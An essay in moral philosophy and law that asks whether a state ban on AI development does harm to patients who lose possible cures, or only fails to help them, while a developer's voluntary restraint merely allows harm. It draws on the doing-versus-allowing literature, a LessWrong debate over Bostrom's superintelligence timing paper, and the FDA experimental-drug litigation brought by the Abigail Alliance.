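# Voluntary Restraint by AI Developers and State Bans on AI Development: Failing to Help or Doing Harm?

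## Failing to help, doing harm and stopping a rescuer

Suppose one company declines to build an AI system that might cure diseases, and a state forbids every company from building it. Both decisions can leave the same patients without a cure. The question is whether the company and the state have done the same kind of thing to those patients, and whether they need equally good reasons.

The company's decision is an example of voluntary restraint, a developer's own choice not to build, train or release a system. The state's decision is a prohibition, a rule or order backed by penalties that forbids others to do so. Many people feel that the company has at worst failed to help, while the state has stopped someone else from helping, which looks harder to justify. Whether they are right depends largely on questions that moral philosophers began debating in the 1960s, after an article about abortion,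 in a debate that has since extended to safety nets and import tariffs.

### Why doing harm needs stronger reasons

To do harm is to be the source of a harm, as when someone pushes another person's head under water. To allow harm is to fail to prevent a harm that one could have prevented, as when someone on the bank does not throw a life preserver. The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing holds that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Fiona Woollard gives the example of a mountain rescue worker who is driving two badly injured men to hospital and sees a third man in the path of a rolling boulder. If the worker stops to free him, the two will die. Driving on seems permissible. But if the boulder were blocking the road and the worker could get through in time only by pushing it onto the third man, pushing it would seem impermissible, even though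 the choice would still be between one life and two.

Whether someone does harm or merely allows it does not depend on intention or certainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, a driver who fatally hits someone without realising it has still killed, and so has a poisoner whose doses had a 20% chance of failing. A legislature that bans an AI system does not want patients to die, and nobody can be sure that the system would have cured them, but neither fact shows that the ban merely allows their deaths. The uncertainty does affect how much harm the legislature is responsible for.

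The modern debate goes back to Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). Foot later explained the difference between doing harm and failing to help by distinguishing negative rights, which are rights against interference, from positive rights, which are rights to aid or support. Negative rights are generally stronger, in that it takes more to justify interfering with someone than withholding goods or services. Most people think it is worse to murder someone for the price of a winter coat than to buy the coat with money they had meant for Oxfam.

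Warren Quinn, who defended the distinction in 1989, tried to show why negative rights have to be stronger. He imagined a morality that lets people injure or kill a man whenever others would gain more than he would lose. The man would be safe only when others would not gain more, and his own refusal would make no difference. Quinn concluded that the man's body would then belong to the community. For it to be his, his say over it must be able to override other people's greater needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frances Howard-Snyder objected that one could divide rights in many other ways and give one group priority (rights over the upper half of the body, say), and that Quinn had not shown what was special about negative rights.

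Woollard's later book tries to fill that gap with an account of ownership, which Blair (2015) sets out in the review *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*. If a car is really mine, other people must leave it alone unless I agree, and I may drive it to work without first finding out whether somebody needs it more. The first condition amounts to a rule against doing harm, and the second to a permission to allow harm.

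A company that declines to build can appeal to that permission. If it had to build whatever would help people most, it would have little say over its own computers and the work it pays for. But the permission has limits. Woollard thinks that people must make substantial one-off sacrifices in emergencies that involve them personally, and smaller regular contributions to ongoing need. So a company that withheld a cheap and safe cure might well wrong the patients, just as the person on the bank wrongs the swimmer.

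Consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes alone, so they reject the distinction between failing to help and doing harm. For them, the company and the state differ only in how much good or harm their decisions lead to.

### The net and the accountant

A state ban on AI development is hard to classify as either failing to help or doing harm. If patients die of a disease that AI would have helped cure, the state did not cause their disease. But the state does more than fail to help. Like someone holding back a person with a life preserver, it prevents a rescue, which means it stops someone else from giving help that would have averted a harm.

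Foot and Quinn agree about the rights behind the distinction but disagree about this kind of case. For Foot, what matters is how an agent relates to the sequence of events that ends in harm. Someone who starts the sequence, or keeps it going when it would have stopped, does harm. Someone who fails to stop it, or who removes an obstacle that would have stopped it, allows harm, even though removing an obstacle takes action. Quinn looks instead at the agent's most direct contribution to the harm. If that contribution is an action, the agent does harm, so removing an obstacle counts as doing harm. Quinn suggested that his account might need amendments for people who withdraw aid but, as Woollard complains, he never explained them.

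Jeff McMahan argued in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993) that neither answer holds in every case. Two of his cases support opposite answers.

In one case, a person jumps from the top of a burning building. A firefighter has set up a self-standing net below and left to do other work. The jumper's enemy removes the net, and the jumper dies. This looks like killing, although the enemy neither lit the fire nor touched the victim.

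In the other case, a donor has given his accountant full power of attorney and learns that, through a misunderstanding, the accountant is about to sign away 10% of the donor's income to save lives in a remote village. The donor phones to stop him, and the villagers die. Although the donor's call stopped help that was on its way, most people see it as a decision not to give.

McMahan explains the contrast with three tests:

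- Did the person who removes the aid also provide it?
- Does the aid sustain itself, or does it need more from the provider?
- Is the aid already working?

On McMahan's account, someone who removes aid merely allows harm if he provided the aid and it either needs more from him or has not yet started to work. Otherwise, he does harm. The donor merely allows harm, since the money is his and has not arrived. The enemy does harm because the net was never his. A firefighter who moves his own net to catch two other people lets the first jumper die, because the net stands by itself but has not yet caught anyone. The same is true if a second firefighter from the same team moves the net, since McMahan lets one person act on another's behalf.

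A company that never builds a system removes nothing, so at most it allows harm. When a company withdraws a system it has released, the result of the tests depends on where the system runs. If patients reach it through the company's own servers, the aid still draws on the company's resources, so switching it off counts as allowing harm. If the company has given out copies that run on other people's machines, the aid is self-sustaining and already working, so the company would do harm by disabling those copies, if it could.

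The state did not provide the aid, so on McMahan's tests a ban does harm, whether or not the system was already working. A state would be in the donor's position if it cancelled its own grant to a laboratory, but not if it forbade privately funded work. But McMahan wrote about aid that is in place or on its way, and a ban may stop a system that nobody has started to build. Woollard mentions preventing the creation of a barrier as a less direct case of the same kind. It would be odd if locking the firefighter in the station counted for much less than taking the net.

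Samuel Rickless objects to this way of sorting cases, arguing that the enemy's malice distorts our judgement and that a passer-by who moved the firefighter's net to save five people would merely allow the first jumper's death. Woollard replies with two cases in which the motive is the same. A man needs a net to save his wife, Violet, from a nearby fire. He allows the jumper's death if he takes his own net from under the jumper, but he does harm if the net belongs to the jumper. This reply counters the charge that motive explains everything, but it makes the distinction between doing and allowing harm depend almost entirely on who owns the net.

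*McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005) raises the other objection, which concerns McMahan's statement that aid is not self-sustaining if it uses "resources that properly belong to the Provider". What properly belongs to people is what they may rightfully use. So McMahan seems to call a withdrawal "letting die" because it is permissible, which means he cannot use the label to explain why it is permissible. The paper proposes instead that someone lets a thing happen only if it would also have happened had that person made no decision at all. By that standard, the donor's phone call causes the villagers' deaths, and a ban that blocks a real cure causes the patients' deaths. However, the paper denies that causing death is in itself harder to justify than letting someone die.

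The circularity is a practical problem for AI bans. When a state claims authority over which systems companies may build, the dispute is about what the companies may rightfully do with their computers.

### A third category

Several philosophers have responded by rejecting the two-way split between doing harm and failing to help. Matthew Hanser treats preventing people from being saved as a separate category. He considers it as bad as letting them die, other things being equal, but worse when the person blocking the resources the victims need does not own those resources.

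Hall (2008), in *Doing Harm, Allowing Harm, and Denying Resources*, argues that denying someone resources is morally distinct, whether or not we also call it doing or allowing harm. Hall holds that the morality of the denial depends on who has a right to the resource, and that political society can distribute resources in a way that it cannot distribute people's bodies. Law already settles much of what companies own and may do with their property, so a new rule about computers is not obviously like snatching a net. But Hall's view does not automatically justify a ban, because the state can be wrong about who has a right to what.

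*Are trade subsidies and tariffs killing the global poor?*, by Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland, is the closest existing work on state policy. It imagines a rich country that puts tariffs on food from a poor one. Exporters in the poor country lose sales, and people there whom the trade would have saved die of poverty. Barry and Øverland ask whether an agent is relevant to a harm through something it did, and whether an unbroken causal process runs from that action to the harm. A country that bombs or poisons another meets both conditions and does harm, while one that fails to help strangers meets neither. A tariff meets only the first, because it is an action but leads to the deaths by blocking something that would have prevented them. Barry and Øverland call this enabling harm.

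They hold that the reasons against enabling harm are stronger than those against allowing it but weaker than those against doing it. They argue for this with a case in which a runaway cart is about to crush one of your limbs. You may stop the cart with a loose rock, even if you could have used the rock to save Sue from a second cart. You may not save your limb by dropping the rock on an innocent person. It seems that you also may not take the rock if it is already shielding Sue from the second cart, though this is arguably less bad than crushing somebody. So you must give up more to avoid enabling a death than to avoid allowing one.

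The number of lives at stake seems to matter more for enabling harm than for doing harm. In another of Barry and Øverland's examples, poverty kills 10,000 people in one country and 1,000 in a second. A trade measure would prevent all the deaths in the first country but double the deaths in the second, for a net saving of 9,000 lives. They think the measure is probably permissible, whereas hardly anyone would accept killing 1,000 people to save 10,000. They find a tariff slightly more troubling than a subsidy because it puts an obstacle in someone's way. A ban on AI systems is a more complete obstacle, since an exporter can pay a tariff and still sell.

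Some evidence suggests that ordinary judgement has this third category. In *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, Barry, Lindauer and Øverland gave people variations on cases with carts and rocks. In one, John takes away a rock that would have stopped the cart. In another, he puts down a rock that keeps Tom from getting out of its path, which is closer to what a ban does. Their results suggest that people class such cases as enabling, and that when judging compensation, they treat a culpable enabler more like someone who did harm and an innocent one more like someone who allowed it. But if blame affects the judgement, people who already dislike a ban will probably see it as more like doing harm.

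The table applies the rival views to a company that declines to build and a state that forbids building. On Jonathan Bennett's view, in the second row, an agent does harm, rather than allowing it, if most of the things the agent could have done would not have led to it. Most of what a legislature could do would leave the companies alone, so a ban counts as doing harm. But Bennett concluded that doing harm is in itself no worse than allowing it.

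| View | What blocking a rescue is | The company | The state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Doing harm | Allows harm | Does harm and needs much stronger reasons |
| Bennett | Doing harm, which is no worse in itself | Allows harm | Does harm, but needs no stronger reasons on that account |
| McMahan | Doing harm, unless the blocker provided the aid and it is unfinished or not yet working | Allows harm | Does harm, except when it withdraws its own support |
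| Rickless | Allowing harm | Allows harm | Allows harm and needs no stronger reasons on that account |
| Hanser | A separate kind, on a par with letting die unless the resources belong to someone else | Allows harm | Does something worse than letting die if the companies own what the patients need |
| Hall | Denial of resources | Allows harm | Must show who has a right to the resources |
| Barry and Øverland | Enabling harm | Allows harm | Enables harm and needs reasons of middling strength |

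The entries in the company's column hardly vary. The main exception would be a company that had committed itself to delivering the cure. Foot noted that an actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance rather than merely allowing it to be spoiled. According to Woollard, this is because everyone normally takes the actor's presence for granted. Blair objects that expectations are a poor basis for distinguishing doing harm from allowing it, because a bomb that sucks the oxygen out of the air still kills people in a war zone where everyone has come to expect such bombs. The objection has some force for AI as well. If the public got used to companies releasing every system they could, it would be strange if that alone made holding one back count as doing harm.

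A state ban is easiest to justify on Bennett's and Rickless's views, but for very different reasons. Bennett denies that the distinction between doing harm and failing to help matters morally, while Rickless accepts that it matters but classes the ban as the kind of act that is easier to justify. On the views of Quinn, McMahan, and Barry and Øverland, the state generally needs better reasons for a ban than a company needs for voluntary restraint.

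### Coercion, legitimacy and the two burdens

The patients may lose just as much in either case. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, discusses a story in which Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Hanna argues that if the Joker harms Robin by preventing a benefit, then Batman's change of mind harms Robin too, since it has the same effect. But Hanna thinks Batman can have reasons that permit him to keep the clubs, whereas the Joker should not interfere, at least not for his usual reasons.

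The Joker only talks, however, whereas coercion means using force or the threat of a penalty to make someone act or refrain from acting. An official coerces a company by threatening to fine it unless it holds a system back, but not by persuading it to do so. Coercion shifts much of the responsibility for the outcome from the company to the state, and it needs its own justification even if no patient loses anything. Comparisons between an AI ban and pointing a gun at a surgeon draw on both facts.

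But coercion is sometimes easy to justify because of what the other person is about to do. Barry and Øverland note that people may use proportionate force to stop someone from killing, even someone who is merely negligent or entirely innocent. In a case from Frances Kamm, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a driver is taking five people to hospital for anti-venom and can arrive in time only by running over a person in the road. The driver may not go on, and someone who stopped the car would be right to do so, even though this would prevent a rescue. If an AI system would endanger people who have not consented to the risk, its developer resembles this driver more than the firefighter. The resemblance is weaker when the risk is small, because Kamm's driver is certain to hit someone.

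Legitimacy is a body's moral right to make and enforce rules for the people it governs. Theories of state authority differ on where this right comes from, but most people accept that a legislature may forbid things that a rival company may not. Quinn remarks that a householder's right to keep out the police is easier to override than the right to keep out other citizens, but that an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. By analogy, a legitimate state may need less justification for a ban than a private group would, and may deserve more blame for a ban without good reason.

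Quinn thought the doctrine of doing and allowing was a claim about the burden of justification, which settles who must give reasons for an act, to whom, and how strong those reasons must be. James Rachels had compared a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath with a man who plans to, finds the boy already unconscious under water and lets him die. The two seem equally wicked, and Rachels inferred that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Quinn answered that an unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die can be equally bad even though killing is much harder to justify. So one can think a company's refusal to release a cure is despicable and still hold that a state would need stronger reasons to forbid the release than the company would need to withhold the cure.

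A ban has to be justified to two groups, and a reason that satisfies one may not satisfy the other. One group is the prohibited parties, the developers whom the ban forbids to act. Even if their system would have helped nobody, they can complain that the state is controlling their work and property by threats. A fair procedure partly answers this complaint, and compensation might too. If the developers had asked for the ban themselves, they would have little to complain about.

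The beneficiaries, those who would have gained from the system, can complain that a ban will leave them ill or let them die. Getting the developers' consent or paying them does not answer that complaint. If one company holds back, the beneficiaries can still turn to its competitors, but an effective ban stops every supplier it covers. Some beneficiaries may also live abroad, outside the state's legitimate authority. The danger to bystanders could justify a ban to both developers and beneficiaries, because developers have no general right to endanger other people and patients have no general right to be rescued at other people's risk. If the system would never have cured anyone, a ban takes nothing from patients, though the state still owes the developers a reason.

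## The surgeon held at gunpoint: an argument that an AI ban does harm

In 2026, people on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, argued about the complaint that patients could bring against an AI ban. The argument began under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026). Bostrom asks when superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all kinds of thinking) should arrive if only the interests of people now alive count. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence might save many of them by curing diseases and reversing ageing. So he compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient.

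In Bostrom's simplest model, people can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence, or 1,400 years with it if they survive its launch. If *p* is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, launching it lengthens their expected lives as long as (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means *p* is below about 97%. In his later models, which allow for safety research and people's dislike of gambles, waiting is often better. Bostrom adds that the analysis alone does not support any particular policy.

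In the comments under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a supporter of faster AI development wrote that a pause would probably cause grave harm to billions of living people by delaying medical progress. A critic replied that delayed medical progress is only "a forgone benefit". The supporter answered that if someone prevented a cure from being developed and he then died of cancer, that person would have harmed him, whatever they called it. When the critic persisted, the supporter argued that someone who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head harms the patient, and that a government does the same when it forcibly stops AI companies from speeding up medicine. He distinguished this from choosing not to advance medicine, which he considered only declining to contribute.

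### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the argument needs something like the following premises:

1. A gunman who stops a surgeon from saving a patient harms the patient.
2. Someone who merely declines to advance medicine does not harm the patients it would have saved.
3. The difference is that the gunman uses force, and anyone who forcibly blocks life-saving help harms the people who needed it.
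4. If governments left them alone, AI companies would speed up medicine enough to save people who will otherwise die.
5. A ban or a pause would block the companies by force.
6. So a ban or a pause would harm those people, whereas a company that held back of its own accord would not.

The critic accepts premise 1 and attacks premise 3. Premise 4 is a forecast, and the argument is no stronger than that forecast. Premise 4 also limits what the analogy covers. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett 2026) makes a similar case for acceleration, but counts greater prosperity and a wider choice of products among the benefits, as well as faster medicine. A ban might well deprive people of prosperity and choice too, but the analogy fits those losses poorly, since having fewer products to choose from is not much like being a patient in surgery.

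The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had made a stronger accusation in October 2023. As Fortune (2023) reported, he wrote that slowing AI at all would lead to deaths, and that deaths which the unbuilt AI could have prevented were "a form of murder". TechRadar quotes the preceding lines, where Andreessen lists car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire among the causes of death that AI can fix.

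Murder ordinarily involves an intention to kill or something close to it, and a legislature acting out of fear for the public has no such intention. Andreessen also makes no clear exception for a company that chooses to slow down, while the supporter on LessWrong does. Without that exception, a laboratory that closed for August would be responsible for deaths. A second article in Fortune (2023) raised the question of the lives that AI could end, and the LessWrong exchange also came to depend on that question.

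### The critic's replies

The critic first denied that force is what makes the gunman's act harmful. The critic argued that a surgeon who stops halfway through an operation and lets the patient die also does harm, without using any force.

This shows that people can do harm without using force, but the argument requires only that using force to block a rescue is enough to count as doing harm. There are also other explanations of what the surgeon does wrong. If the patient bleeds to death from the incision, the surgeon has killed her. If she dies of the original disease, McMahan's tests imply that he has let her die, because the help was his own and required more work from him, though he would still have broken a commitment she was relying on. So the example mainly damages premise 2, which needs an exception for people who have started to help or promised to. That exception would not cover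 a company that has never offered anyone a cure.

The critic's next example is more of a threat to premise 3. The critic said that forcing a scientist to retire harms the scientist but not the people who would have benefited from the scientist's discoveries. In this case, force prevents people from being helped but apparently doesn't harm them.

But the example may be persuasive because its outcome is uncertain. The scientist might have discovered nothing, and a colleague might make the discovery anyway. Suppose instead that she has already found the cure, nobody else knows it, and someone locks her up the night before she can publish. The patients who die seem to have much the same complaint as the patient whose surgeon is held at gunpoint. An AI ban lies somewhere between the two versions. As with an ordinary forced retirement, nobody can be sure that the cures would come, but if the ban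 covers every developer, no colleagues are left who could find them instead.

The critic also appealed to the law. Cancer patients sue the factory whose carcinogen made them ill, but not a scientist who retired a year short of finding the cure or an agency that refused to fund the research. The supporter conceded that nobody would be able to sue policymakers for delaying medicine, but did not see why that mattered.

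The supporter seems right about this. The scientist and the agency are both withholding their own help, so neither resembles the gunman. Whether a lawsuit succeeds also depends on who can prove what, and on whether the law protects legislators from being sued for the laws they pass. Courts can also hold people liable for blocking a rescue. The critic added that even without a working legal system, most people would think it wrong to take revenge on someone who had forced a scientist to retire early. That is probably true, but most people would also think it wrong to take revenge on a careless driver, even though the driver has certainly done harm.

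The critic also argued that people have no right to the results of scientists' work unless public money has already paid for them. This is a good reason to think that a scientist may retire, but a much weaker reason to think that an outsider may stop her from working. If a stranger is about to throw me a life preserver, I may have no right to it, but I can still complain about the man who holds her back. The critic's point would help a government that had some claim of its own over the companies' computers or research, because the dispute would then be about who has a right to what, as it is for Hall. The exception for public money could count against a government, though. A state may be free to stop funding a laboratory, but if taxpayers have already paid for a cure, patients have a better claim to it than they have to a private company's work.

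A death can have more than one cause, and people tend to mention the one that interests them. The critic also observed, correctly, that most people, when asked what killed a sick person, will name the disease and not whoever has slowed down science. But a disease also kills the patient whose surgeon is held at gunpoint, and the critic agrees that the gunman harms her.

The last reply was about the word "harm". The critic admitted to having been sloppy, since anyone who dies does suffer a harm, but had meant to deny that regulators do the harm and bear moral responsibility for it. Saying that a pause would "cause grave harm" puts an extra burden on the pause's supporters, because a policy that harms people has to meet a higher standard than one that fails to help them. On this view, it would be fairer to say that regulation has a cost in human lives. The critic noted that even this wording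 treats faster development as the default, but it makes no further moral claim. Bostrom himself seems to prefer the word "cost".

I find this the most useful of the replies, though it does not settle the matter. The critic is right that the word "harm" carries a burden of justification. But the surgeon case was meant to show that a ban deserves that burden, and calling the deaths a "cost" does not answer the case because it ignores the role of the gun. Barry and Øverland's term, "enabling harm", would be less loaded than either word.

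The supporter was not consistent about this either. When the critic brought up lawsuits, the supporter said the point was whether a death is a harm we should try to mitigate. If that is the point, the gun is irrelevant, because the patient also dies when the surgeon stays at home. A supporter who cares only about the deaths should worry nearly as much about companies that hold back as about states that ban AI development. To blame the state in particular, the supporter needs premise 3 and has to defend it against the case of the scientist forced to retire.

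### How much depends on the risk

One reply pointed out that the cancer example assumes that developing the cure has no serious side effects for other people. The supporter agreed that the case for acceleration depends in large part on the risk being low, but rejected the argument that even a low risk would be too much because more than 10^23 people might live in the future and their interests would far outweigh those of everyone alive today.

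The concession does not affect premises 1 to 6, none of which mentions risk. A ban could harm patients and still be right if the danger it averted was great enough. To conclude that governments should not ban or pause AI, the supporter needs a further premise, that the danger does not justify the harm, and the low risk is the supporter's reason for it. The need for this premise is easy to miss in the surgeon case because an ordinary operation endangers nobody except the patient.

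Bostrom's models do not supply the missing premise, because launching can be optimal in them even when the risk is high. Another commenter rebuilt one of the models in code, starting with a 50% chance of catastrophe and letting safety improve by 5% a year. Launching was optimal in that model while the chance that everyone would die was still 32%. The commenter pointed out that, in these models, a 32% chance of killing everyone is no worse than killing 32% of people for certain so that the rest can live much longer. Most people would find the second option horrifying.

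The commenter had earlier made a more extreme version of this comparison, in which 97% of people are killed so that the other 3% can live much longer. Bostrom answered that there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from "allowing technological progress to continue", even if the consequences were the same. The distinction between doing and allowing harm may excuse a government that leaves the companies alone, but it does not excuse a company whose system kills people. Anyone who uses the distinction to condemn a ban must also count it against dangerous development.

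### Changing the surgeon's case

Suppose first that the surgeon simply declines to operate. The patient may die, but nobody has threatened anyone, and she can look for another surgeon. Unless he had taken on her case or could save her without much sacrifice, he has probably done her no wrong. A company that chooses not to build AI is like this surgeon. If he is the only one who can do the operation, she loses as much as she would if a gunman stopped him, and he needs better reasons for refusing, but he is still deciding about his own work.

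Now a gunman bursts in and stops a surgeon who was willing to help. If nobody else could have helped the patient, her prospects are the same as before. But an outsider with no right to make the decision has made it by threatening the surgeon. That gives the surgeon a complaint of his own, like the developers' complaint against a ban. On the supporter's premises, an AI ban is like the gunman's intervention.

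A government differs from a gunman, however. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* begins with the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's remark that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head, since people who refuse to pay face fines, then jail, and then bullets if they try to escape. But the essay distinguishes two kinds of violence. One difference is that the surgeon's gunman answers to nobody, whereas a statute normally gives warning, and companies can challenge it in court or campaign to repeal it. This weakens the surgeon's complaint more than the patient's, since a right of appeal does little for a patient who will die before the hearing.

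In the next version, the hospital stops the operation because it endangers the ward. Suppose the only suitable anaesthetic leaks, and each of the 20 patients next door would have a 1% chance of dying from it. The operation would save one life and take 0.2 lives on average, so someone who judged only by outcomes would let it go ahead. Someone who thinks doing harm is harder to justify than failing to help might not, because the surgeon would be saving his patient by endangering people who had not agreed to the risk. If each of them had a 10% chance of dying, the operation would kill two people on average, and both judges would stop it. The hospital would still be preventing a rescue, and the surgeon's patient would still die, but the hospital would now have a reason she could be expected to accept. She could also reasonably ask whether it might move the other patients out first, which is roughly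 what people who favour a temporary pause on AI development have in mind.

The hospital is the closest match for a ban if AI poses a serious risk to bystanders. But almost everyone who might gain from superintelligence would also be exposed to its risks, so the bystanders in this ward are mostly patients who could use the operation themselves. Bostrom argues, in effect, that they are all dying and should want to take the chance, but many of them do not. Olle Häggström, who is 58, responded to Bostrom's paper by calling the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances, and he fears that the race to superintelligence will kill him before he is 65. A gamble that suits an 80-year-old with cancer may be terrible for her grandchildren, and her consent does not cover them.

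One commenter complained that Bostrom's surgery comparison leaves out the patient's wishes and hands the decision to a utilitarian planner. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably has the final say, and that analysing the trade-offs can inform a choice without settling who should make it. Suppose the person who stops the surgeon is a delegate the patient has appointed to make her medical decisions. If the delegate acts within that authority, the patient has much less to complain about, even if the decision turns out badly. The surgeon has little to complain about either, since he never had a right to operate without consent.

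An elected legislature is something like a medical delegate, which is why a ban by a legitimate state differs from a ban by a gang. But a medical delegate is supposed to decide for the good of one patient, while legislators have to weigh their constituents' interests against each other. A sick voter may have voted for the losing side, and patients abroad did not choose the legislature at all. One voter who wants the cure also cannot overrule a parliament the way a patient who is awake and asking for the operation can overrule her delegate. A legislature's authority therefore gives it a limited right to settle the disagreement among the people in the ward, more than it shows that each patient has agreed to go without the cure.

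In the last version, the surgeon is still in training and may never operate. Someone bars him from medical school. No patient is waiting for him, and nobody will ever be able to identify who died as a result. That makes the expected harm smaller and gives the authorities time to change their minds. If they let him in six months later and no one had needed him in the meantime, patients have lost little or nothing. But a government that closed every medical school for 20 years would still cause many deaths, even if nobody could name a victim in advance. How much patients lose depends on how likely the trainee was to qualify, how many people he would have saved and whether anyone else could have saved them.

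On the critic's premises, the trainee is the best match for a ban, since the critic thinks that forcing a scientist out of research does no harm to the people the research might have helped. The supporter would say that the trainee is about to qualify and still has a gun to his head. A ban on superintelligence seems to me to combine several of these cases. It is like a hospital that bars a trainee from learning an operation that might save nearly everyone in the building or kill them all. If the danger is small and the cures are close, the hospital is acting more like the gunman than its authority makes it seem. But if the danger is anything like 32%, it would be strange to say that the hospital is the one doing harm.

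## Experimental drugs: the regulator that forbids and the company that refuses

American drug law creates a situation close to that of the surgeon held at gunpoint. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stops companies from selling a new drug until trials have shown that it is safe and effective, and some patients die while the trials are still running. In 2003 a group representing dying patients sued over this rule. In 2018 Congress gave such patients much of what the group had asked for, but few drugs have reached them that way, partly because companies may still refuse to provide them.

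### The Abigail Alliance's lawsuit

Frank Burroughs founded the Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs after his daughter Abigail died of cancer in 2001. The Alliance sued on behalf of terminally ill patients who had run out of approved treatments and could not get into a trial. These patients wanted access to drugs that had passed only Phase I, in which researchers give a drug to 20 to 80 people, mainly to find out whether it is safe enough to keep testing. Phase II enrols up to several hundred people and Phase III up to several thousand. According to the Alliance, the average drug took nearly seven years to get through all three phases.

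The FDA already let some patients have unapproved drugs. But the Alliance complained that these programmes were tiny and that companies had little reason to take part, because they could charge no more than their costs. It asked the FDA to let companies sell drugs to terminally ill patients after Phase I. The FDA refused, saying that most experimental cancer drugs are potentially lethal and that doctors and patients need a reasonable idea of the risks first. The Alliance then sued to stop the FDA from blocking sales to these patients by willing companies. It did not ask the government to pay for treatment or to make any company supply a drug.

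Much of the case was about how strong a justification the government needed. The US Constitution forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of life or liberty without due process of law, and the Supreme Court has held that this protects certain fundamental rights with deep roots in the country's history. The government can restrict one of these rights only if it has a compelling reason and the rule closely fits that reason, while any other restriction needs only a rational connection to a legitimate aim.

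In *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2006), a D.C. Circuit panel voted two to one to revive the suit, which a trial judge had dismissed. Judge Judith Rogers, writing for the panel, found a long tradition of letting people act to save their own lives. Congress had not required proof that drugs work until 1962. The Supreme Court had also recognised a patient's right to refuse life-sustaining treatment, and Rogers thought that a patient who may choose to die this way must also be free to take a risky drug that might keep her alive. The panel sent the case back so that the FDA could try to show a compelling reason for keeping the drugs from the patients, but did not order the agency to allow access.

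The full D.C. Circuit reheard the case and sided with the FDA by eight votes to two in *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2007). Judge Thomas Griffith, who had dissented in 2006, wrote the majority opinion, and Rogers now wrote the dissent. Griffith found a tradition of regulating dangerous drugs that went back to a Virginia statute of 1736. He also noted that all the trial phases test safety, so a drug that has passed Phase I has not been shown to be safe for general use. Since the majority saw no fundamental right to experimental drugs, the FDA needed only a rational basis for its policy, and protecting patients from potentially unsafe drugs met that standard. Griffith added that the Alliance could take its arguments to Congress.

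That settled the legal question but not the ethical one. *Abigail Alliance, Fundamental Rights, and the Declaration of Independence*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, says the majority was clearly right about the Constitution but calls it "abhorrent" that a government would deny dying people the means to try to save themselves.

### Self-defence, necessity and rescue

The Alliance also argued from the common law, the rules that judges have built up case by case. The common law allows people in mortal danger to do things that would otherwise be illegal, and the Alliance compared its members to them.

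A person under attack may use reasonable force, even if fighting back makes serious injury more likely. Rogers saw no reason to treat a diseased cell differently from a human or animal attacker. Griffith answered that taking an unproven and possibly unsafe drug is not reasonable force. Whoever is right, self-defence bears mainly on whether the patient may take the drug, and less on what the FDA does to her by keeping it away.

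The necessity defence excuses people who break the law to avoid a greater evil. In an English case of 1609, the judges held that passengers could throw somebody else's goods overboard to save their lives. Griffith replied that the defence fails once a legislature has weighed the evils itself, as Congress had done for experimental drugs. Rogers agreed that Congress can override the common law but thought this irrelevant to whether people have an underlying right to save themselves. As a moral argument, Griffith's reply works only if Congress has the authority to weigh a patient's risks for her, which the Alliance disputed.

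The argument from interference with rescue is the most relevant to bans. The D.C. Circuit panel noted that the common law imposes no general duty to rescue but holds people liable for getting in a rescuer's way. American law therefore treats a bystander who does nothing differently from one who obstructs a rescuer.

The usual statement of the rule is section 326 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs. Going by the text that an Idaho court quoted in *Riggs v. Colis*, the injured person has to show that:

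- the defendant prevented a third person from giving aid;
- the defendant did so intentionally;
- the aid was necessary to prevent physical harm;
- the lack of that aid caused the harm.

In the Idaho case, the dispute was about intention, because Colis said he drew his knife to defend himself, not to stop a rescue. The FDA does intend to stop the sale. It does not want patients to die, but the only intention section 326 requires is to prevent the aid. (Section 327 covers people who prevent aid through negligence.)

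The rule also applies only if someone would otherwise have helped. The plaintiff in *Barnes v. Dungan*, a New York case, argued that the defendant had a duty not to interfere with someone who was "willing and able" to give medical help. If no company would have sold the drug, the FDA has not stopped anyone from helping.

Having no duty to help is a poor defence for somebody who stops another person from helping. Recreation Law's *Stopping a rescue when someone is willing to perform may create liability* (2011) describes a lawsuit over a death that cardiopulmonary resuscitation might have prevented. The defendants argued that they had no legal duty to provide emergency care, but the appeals court let the claim go ahead, partly because of section 326. Officials are not automatically exempt. Rogers cited a decision that a deputy sheriff had violated the Constitution by interfering with efforts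 to save a drowning boy.

An earlier version of the rule, from 1934, applied only to people who acted "without a privilege to do so", meaning without legal permission. A fire officer who stops a father from running back into a burning house may be preventing a rescue, but he is entitled to keep people out. Privilege plays much the same role in this rule as legitimacy does in the moral argument. Someone who invokes it concedes that he blocked a rescue but claims he was justified. The FDA could have made that argument, since Congress had given it the power to keep unapproved drugs off the market. But the majority in 2007 answered the Alliance by denying that the drugs were necessary aid.

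### Is an unproven drug a rescue?

Griffith argued that nobody can know whether an experimental drug is necessary to save a patient until the trials are over, and that most such drugs turn out to be useless. The D.C. Circuit majority cited a finding that only 5% of cancer drugs that enter clinical trials win approval. Fewer than a third of those that pass Phase I advance from Phase II to Phase III.

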